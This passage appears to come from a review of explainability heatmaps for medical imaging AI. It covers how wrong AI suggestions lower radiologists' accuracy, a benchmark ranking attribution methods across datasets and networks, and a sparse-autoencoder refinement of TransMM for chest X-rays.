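Wrong advice can greatly reduce readers' accuracy even when no explanation accompanies it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A heatmap would be valuable if it helped readers reject wrong suggestions, but in the 2024 experiment most physicians still got such cases wrong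 with either kind of explanation.

These accuracy figures may not apply in a clinic. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of radiographers and students, viewed X-rays one at a time on their own devices and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. The differences in accuracy between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

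### Other scans and newer networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. It ranked each method from 1 (best) to 11 (worst) on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability, then averaged the ranks. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans, so its results on everyday photographs would have been a poor reason to choose it for CT scans.

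The best method also depended on the network. For images of tissue, cells and blood under a microscope, the leaders were:

| Network | Best method on microscope images | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad (tied) | 4.17 |
| ViT-Base | Grad-CAM | not given here |
| CLIP | Occlusion | 4.44 |

The best method on ResNet-50 and the best on CLIP each averaged only about fourth place, so neither did well on every measure. CLIP's image network has the same architecture as this ViT-Base, which suggests that training, as well as architecture, affects the ranking.

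These results provide little evidence about misdiagnoses, because Kowsar and colleagues scored only correctly classified images. They also excluded both chest X-ray datasets, where severe class imbalance had produced degenerate predictions. Their localisation measures are forms of the insertion test, so they don't measure whether a heatmap matches a pathologist's outline.

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tried to improve the heatmaps themselves. The starting point was TransMM, which combines a transformer's attention weights with the gradients of the chosen class. Šula's version adds three steps:

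1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, lists the features present in each image patch.
2. The method multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient for the chosen class, and combines the products into one score per patch.
3. These scores strengthen or weaken the attention given to each patch before TransMM passes relevance back.

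On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and everyday photographs, the new heatmaps did better than TransMM's on all three faithfulness measures. The relative gains ranged from 1.8% to 10.8% on a pixel-removal test and from 9.7% to 43.0% on the correlation between scores and measured effects, though not all were statistically significant. A 43% gain on a correlation of 0.10, for example, would raise it only to 0.143. Activations or gradients alone were not enough to produce the improvement.
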